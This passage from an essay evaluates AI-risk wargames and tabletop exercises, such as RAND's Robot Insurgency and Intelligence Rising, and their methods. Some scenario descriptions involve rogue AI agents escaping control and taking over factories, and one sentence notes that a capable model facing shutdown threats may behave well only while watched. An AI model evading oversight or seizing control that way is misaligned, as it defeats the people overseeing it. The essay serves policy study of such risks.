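4. In the second move (RAND says "turn"), the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players go through the same steps again.
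5. They look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from different runs and identify the judgements players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they wished already existed.

The players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a session many times. Dark Winter was run only once, so it is impossible to tell which of its players' decisions any group would have made and which were particular to that group. By about October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players in each run.

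### Where the format came from

RAND developed the Day After method to study nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s it ran four scenarios for the US Air Force about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, report that 239 people took part, including Pentagon staff, congressional aides and a few journalists. Groups of six to 12 acted as the president's advisers. They wrote the president a memo on the day of the crisis and another on the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon. They then went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered what policies might have prevented the crisis.

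Millot and colleagues had considered several other methods. A review of published work would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They also considered a two-sided game in which one team played a new nuclear power, but rejected it because each game might unfold differently, making the players' strategies hard to compare, and because running it would distract the researchers from observing.

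RAND still fixes the events in its AI exercises. This lets it compare discussions across dozens of groups, but it learns little about how an opponent would respond to the players' decisions.

The nuclear exercises came eight years before Dark Winter, so Dark Winter can't have been the origin of this format. Smith and colleagues credit RAND's own method, and their reference list doesn't include any biothreat exercise. Both formats simulate the National Security Council and give it a worsening crisis, but their designers could easily have copied that from the real council. If there was any borrowing, Dark Winter's designers must have borrowed from RAND, and there's no sign that they did.

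RAND has some personnel and funding ties to the biothreat exercises. Gerald Epstein, a senior scientist at RAND, played in the 2025 Munich exercise. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had earlier funded Clade X, supported both the Munich exercise and RAND's AI work. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first move, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second move, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, for no known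 reason. This is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected, and the responses were incompatible:

- If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deploy forces to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
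- If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

Some steps made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But the most effective responses to one attacker ruled out the most effective responses to another. For example, a government can't easily mobilise against Beijing and ask for its help in the same week.

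The organisers deliberately left the attacker unknown, which made it almost inevitable that players would ask for better ways to identify one. The conflict between the responses is more interesting, because players worked it out for themselves in every run.

Many players also said that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This finding is less informative, because the organisers had decided how far the AI would spread. Players in every run wanted to attack it anyway but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed among themselves. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

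The players were less senior than those in Dark Winter. Across the four runs, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 seats, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. The third run had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs an issue came up in but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether former senior officials argued differently from junior analysts. They also changed the scenario slightly between runs, which makes the runs a little harder to compare.

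Some of these results also appeared in much earlier exercises on cyberattacks. In the first half of 1995, RAND ran a Day After exercise six times, using a scenario about a cyberattack in a conflict with Iran. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) concluded that the United States might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it. Their players doubted that shutting down infrastructure would work, or that the government could do it in a crisis. Thirty years later, the Robot Insurgency players asked how to shut down selected systems, and they also doubted that the government could manage it.

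One explanation is that the problem is real and nobody has solved it. Another is that security experts in a simulated meeting about a cyberattack tend to give the same answers, whatever the attacker is. Both are probably partly true. Smith and colleagues may run the scenario again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, which is a good way to make progress. If the discussion goes no better, attribution mattered less than the players thought.

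### Viral Uplift

RAND has also built a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players.

The players disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for an old threat or had created something fundamentally new. They also had to weigh restricting AI models against targeting the people who might misuse them, and security against scientific and commercial progress. The organisers wrote both the accident and the race into the scenario, so the exercise can't show how likely either is.

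The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This result comes from ten groups, which makes it one of the better supported in the AI exercises, but it is also one of the least specific to AI. Nunn had asked the Senate for effective disease surveillance in 2001. Surveillance would help with any pandemic, including a natural one, so it is a safe investment, but it doesn't settle what a government should do about the AI model that designed the virus.

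### Serving officials in Europe

Three European exercises used the format with players who, unlike most in the biothreat series, still work in government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes the sessions, which RAND's European branch developed with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

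In the first move, criminals are using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. This gives ministers some leverage over the company, but using that leverage means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. They also have no reliable way to test the model, so they depend on what the developer tells them.

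In the second move, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. This is clever design, because a plan that relies on one cooperative company seems adequate until then. But the release, like the vaccine shortage in Dark Winter, happens whatever the players decide, so the exercise can't show whether a better decision in the first move would have helped.

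Several of the sessions' priorities follow directly from the set-up. Players who can't test a model will naturally ask for independent testers, and players who depend on a developer for information will ask for rules on sharing it. The best result is that players spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them, and therefore wanted governments to agree in advance on what counts as one. Officials in a real crisis could easily lose time the same way, especially if the attacks build up gradually.

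### Other exercises and their effect on policy

The best candidate for a policy product from these exercises is a US guide to sharing information about AI incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US computer networks, held a four-hour exercise on AI security incidents with dozens of AI experts. According to SC Magazine's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA*, an official said the exercise would feed into a playbook for government and industry. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It is voluntary, so the effect is modest, but officials had tied it to the exercise beforehand.

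Exercises held by other governments have produced less so far. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, prepared one on AI and cyberattacks for the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, as its *AI & Cyber* (2025) shows. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, but describes its findings as preliminary. In October 2026, Japan's finance minister said that the G7 countries would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, with attention to the financial system, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), but officials had not announced a date.

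Neither NTI nor RAND appears to have traced a law or a budget to its AI exercises. The national AI safety institutes that NTI recommends wouldn't count as a result of the exercises, because ten countries and the European Union had already made commitments on them in Seoul in 2024. Dark Winter influenced the vaccine stockpile only after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, and the AI exercises may also have little influence until something goes badly wrong.

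AI companies are also preparing for a public revolt, as Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, compared the companies' sessions to Pentagon war games. The companies use the same "day after" label as RAND, but that is not evidence that they use RAND's method.

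## AI games in which players' choices change the outcome

In RAND's exercises, the organisers decide how the crisis develops, whereas in Intelligence Rising, a wargame about the competition to build advanced AI, that depends mostly on the other players. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise in which people could try almost anything, and its designers added firmer rules in 2019. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe both versions, which they had tried at more than 30 events with three to 70 people.

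The free-form games could have odd endings. One finished in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income that kept most people content, Chinese plans for a small city on Mars, and reports of a newly built AGI. Sources in the game were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe. Games like this are hard to compare, as Avin and colleagues admit.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

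The later version, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues studied, has four teams. Two play states, the United States and China, and two play AI companies such as Alphabet or Baidu. A turn works roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate. They can offer each other data, money, staff or cooperation on safety.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. A state might regulate or break up a company, a company might lobby a state, and anyone might spy on anyone.
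3. Each team divides its research effort among projects, openly or in secret. The technologies form a tree, so a team has to develop the earlier ones before it can start on the later ones. Effort spent on research is not available for making products.
4. A facilitator decides what happened and tells the teams how the world has changed.

The 2020 rules used dice for some of the adjudication. A team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it had put into a project, while the facilitator judged most other actions. The designers also kept a score for "world chaos", which covered side effects of AI, such as states neglecting inequality or climate change because of AI hype.

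Secret research matters a lot in these games. If two teams agree to stop work on a dangerous technology and one then announces nothing, the other can't tell whether its rival has stopped or hidden the project. The second team can trust its rival, spy on it, or restart its own research as a precaution, so a crisis can develop from the players' choices without the designers scripting it.

### What happened in 43 games

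Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams repeatedly raced each other to build more powerful AI, which destabilised the game's world. Espionage made cybersecurity critical, because a team that steals a rival's work wipes out the rival's lead. International agreements emerged but were fragile.

Avin and colleagues report similar behaviour in the early games. In almost all of them, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even after previous advances had turned out to be dangerous. A good outcome often required cooperation on safety. Cooperation was easier if it started early or if an accident gave everyone a common threat. After such an accident, teams sometimes forgave earlier sabotage and spying.

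The races are fairly weak evidence about the real world because the rules encourage them. Having a technology tree encourages players to advance through it, and the designers made talent scarce partly to explore competition. The missing surge capacity in Dark Winter creates the same problem. The fragile agreements are better evidence, because the rules allow cheating but don't require it, and real companies and states can also hide research.

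A more serious limit is that the designers were judging their own game. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox are three of the study's four authors, and its findings come from the lead facilitators' experience of running the games. Facilitators decide which actions succeed. If they believe that cooperation on safety prevents disasters, teams that cooperate will tend to avoid disasters, and the facilitators will observe that cooperation works. An independent party ran the structured questioning of the facilitators, which helps prevent leading questions but can't remove this circularity. A better check would be to give the same moves to several facilitators with different views about AI and compare their rulings.

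### Where the design came from

Intelligence Rising has little visible connection to the biothreat exercises. The literature review by Avin and colleagues cites no biothreat exercise. It starts with Prussian wargames and moves on to business games, in which companies compete for market share, and to role-play in politics, education and medicine. The medical source is about teaching students to communicate with patients.

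The later study also draws on futures studies, the field that includes scenario planning, and cites one paper on pandemic wargames, *Preparing for Future Pandemics* (Milne and Longworth, 2020). Milne and Longworth, both economists, wanted governments to rehearse the medical, economic and financial effects of a pandemic together, and they discuss Crimson Contagion, the US government's influenza exercise. Their paper can't have shaped the original design of Intelligence Rising, because it appeared in August 2020, after the game already had its rules.

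### A person playing the AI

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* forecast, runs an exercise in which one participant plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking that role. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and his character became more capable every round, including at training even more powerful systems.

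Adler began by rolling dice to decide the AI's character, a sensible way to handle something the other players couldn't know in a real crisis either. One group might face a trustworthy AI and the next a treacherous one, so the organisers don't have to decide beforehand whether AI would be trustworthy, which is heavily disputed in the field.

Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence. His plans were probably worse than a real one's would be, so the exercise may make a hostile AI look easier to beat than it would be. A player who enjoys the part could also make the AI a more theatrical villain than any real system. Smallpox exercises don't have this problem, because a virus makes no plans for a player to imitate.

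### What a scripted outbreak leaves out

Avin and colleagues collect several conditions under which role-play is useful, including that the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, that nobody has a clear list of the available choices, and that the parties are in conflict. An outbreak meets these conditions in part. The leaders in Atlantic Storm were in conflict over vaccine, but the central threat in that exercise was a virus, which doesn't make decisions.

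It also has measurable properties. Researchers could dispute Dark Winter's transmission rate because they had dozens of real smallpox outbreaks to compare it with. Milne and Longworth point out that outbreak models take their values from past epidemics but can still forecast poorly. In a test they cite on the West African Ebola epidemic, forecasts were reliable for only a week or two ahead, but they could at least be checked against what happened.

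For RAND's Robot Insurgency, the equivalent numbers would include how quickly rogue agents copy themselves, how many data centres they can break into and how long it takes people to lock them out. No agreed model supplies these numbers, so the scenario's designers had to choose them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that probabilities are not the only thing missing, because nobody can write a complete list of what might go wrong with advanced AI. Regulators assessing a new drug, by contrast, already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it.

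Exercise designers who use a script also have to decide in advance how rivals will respond. If the United States restricts exports of AI chips, China might stockpile chips, steal designs, build its own factories or offer a deal, and the best American policy depends on which of these the United States expects. The script can include only one of them, so players learn only how their policy fares against that response. In Intelligence Rising, the people playing China can choose whichever response hurts the American side most.

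AI systems may also change their behavior in response to the players' strategy, whereas smallpox symptoms don't change because officials impose a quarantine. If officials announce that they will shut down any model that behaves suspiciously, a sufficiently capable model has a reason to behave well while they are watching.

The contrast isn't absolute, because people respond to an outbreak even if the virus doesn't. Milne and Longworth attribute most of the economic cost of COVID-19 to the precautions that the public, companies and governments took. They criticize many earlier pandemic exercises for ignoring these effects. That criticism doesn't apply to Event 201, which focused mainly on businesses and trade, though companies took part mostly as partners in the response.

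In an AI crisis, the government may have to act against a company. In Dark Winter, the federal government owned the vaccine and could decide where to send it. But when a government wants to pause an AI model, a private developer may run the model, understand it best and employ most of the people who could fix it. The ministers in the European exercises faced this problem with FlowGPT, but the organisers scripted the developer's actions. In Intelligence Rising, the developer is another team, which can refuse, bargain, lobby or continue its research in secret. Some early players founded new organisations that the designers hadn't planned for.

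### In defence of scripts

There is still a good case for a script, because it keeps players' attention on the decisions the organisers want to study and makes runs comparable. If one group of officials faces a blockade of Taiwan and another faces a stock market crash, there isn't much point in comparing their advice. RAND rejected a two-sided nuclear game partly because it needed to compare runs.

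Intelligence Rising provides some support for this view. Avin and colleagues found that the growing number of research options could overwhelm players, who then chose at random, took the first acceptable option, or fixed on one distant technology. Many also had little idea what the head of an AI laboratory does. An official with two hours might learn more from making one hard decision than from working through a technology tree.

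So whether to script a game should depend on the question it is meant to answer. A scripted game can test whether officials know who has the authority to disconnect a data centre. It is a bad way to find out whether an AI treaty would hold, because the scriptwriter has to decide in advance whether anyone breaks the treaty.

### Varying one condition at a time

Organisers can also use a script as the fixed part of an experiment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), whose John Hamre had the idea for Dark Winter, did this with a nuclear crisis in early 2023 and described the game in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had promised to defend Orange State against Purple State, a nuclear rival. The countries were fictional so that players would bring fewer opinions about China or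 Russia to the game.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far Purple State had built AI into its military and intelligence services. Purple State then escalated in the same way for everybody, from a diplomatic crisis to missile strikes on Orange State and finally to large conventional attacks on Green State itself. Players didn't know that its moves were fixed. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Later, they chose military options and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

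Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. The groups used similar mixtures of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, aimed at similar parts of the rival's military networks, and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. The exception was the last round, when players who didn't know about Purple State's AI chose stronger conventional attacks.

That exception is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. CSIS reports about six comparisons. Even if there were no real differences, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have changed several players' answers.

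The lack of other differences is also weak evidence, because 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the first round, the players who knew about the AI chose the mildest type of response ten times, compared with four in the other group. CSIS nevertheless concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The experiment couldn't have shown this even with more players, because both groups faced a rival that used AI. It tested the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI, and CSIS suggests adding a version in which the rival has none.

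The method is still much better than comparing whichever groups happened to turn up. But CSIS held only two exercises, and a firm answer would take many more. If RAND reruns Robot Insurgency with players who can identify the attacker, it could choose those groups at random and keep the attacker's identity unclear to the others. The AI Futures Project could use its dice similarly, comparing what players did when the AI was trustworthy with what they did when it wasn't.

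### Separate people for the story and the odds

Randomised games can show how players respond to a crisis, but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues propose having people who had no part in writing the scenario estimate its likelihood. Their model is an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In one example, a car bomb explodes in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of TNT and the wind speed, and insurers must estimate their losses.

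In the AI version, one organisation would write a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The organisation would publish the results, then repeat the process with a new scenario. The expected loss per year is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. If the underwriters thought that an attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion, it would add $2 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who considered only past disasters would leave out that $2 billion.

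Separating the writers from the underwriters matters most for frightening scenarios. Writers want a gripping story, and after weeks of work on it they may well overestimate its probability. Underwriters can read the same story and judge its probability to be close to zero. Dark Winter had no such check, because its designers both wrote the story and chose the transmission rate.

Underwriters could still be badly wrong. Carpenter and colleagues accept that nobody can check an estimate against a disaster that hasn't happened. They include random errors in their model, but they assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. If a vivid story frightens all the underwriters, or if they all dismiss it because nothing like it has happened before, consulting more underwriters won't correct the error.

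The proposal also gives the less predictable games a clearer purpose. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that players in a competitive wargame could generate the scenarios, and they cite Intelligence Rising as an early effort of this kind. Even a strange and very unlikely ending would then be useful, because the facilitators could pass it on to people whose job is to estimate its probability.
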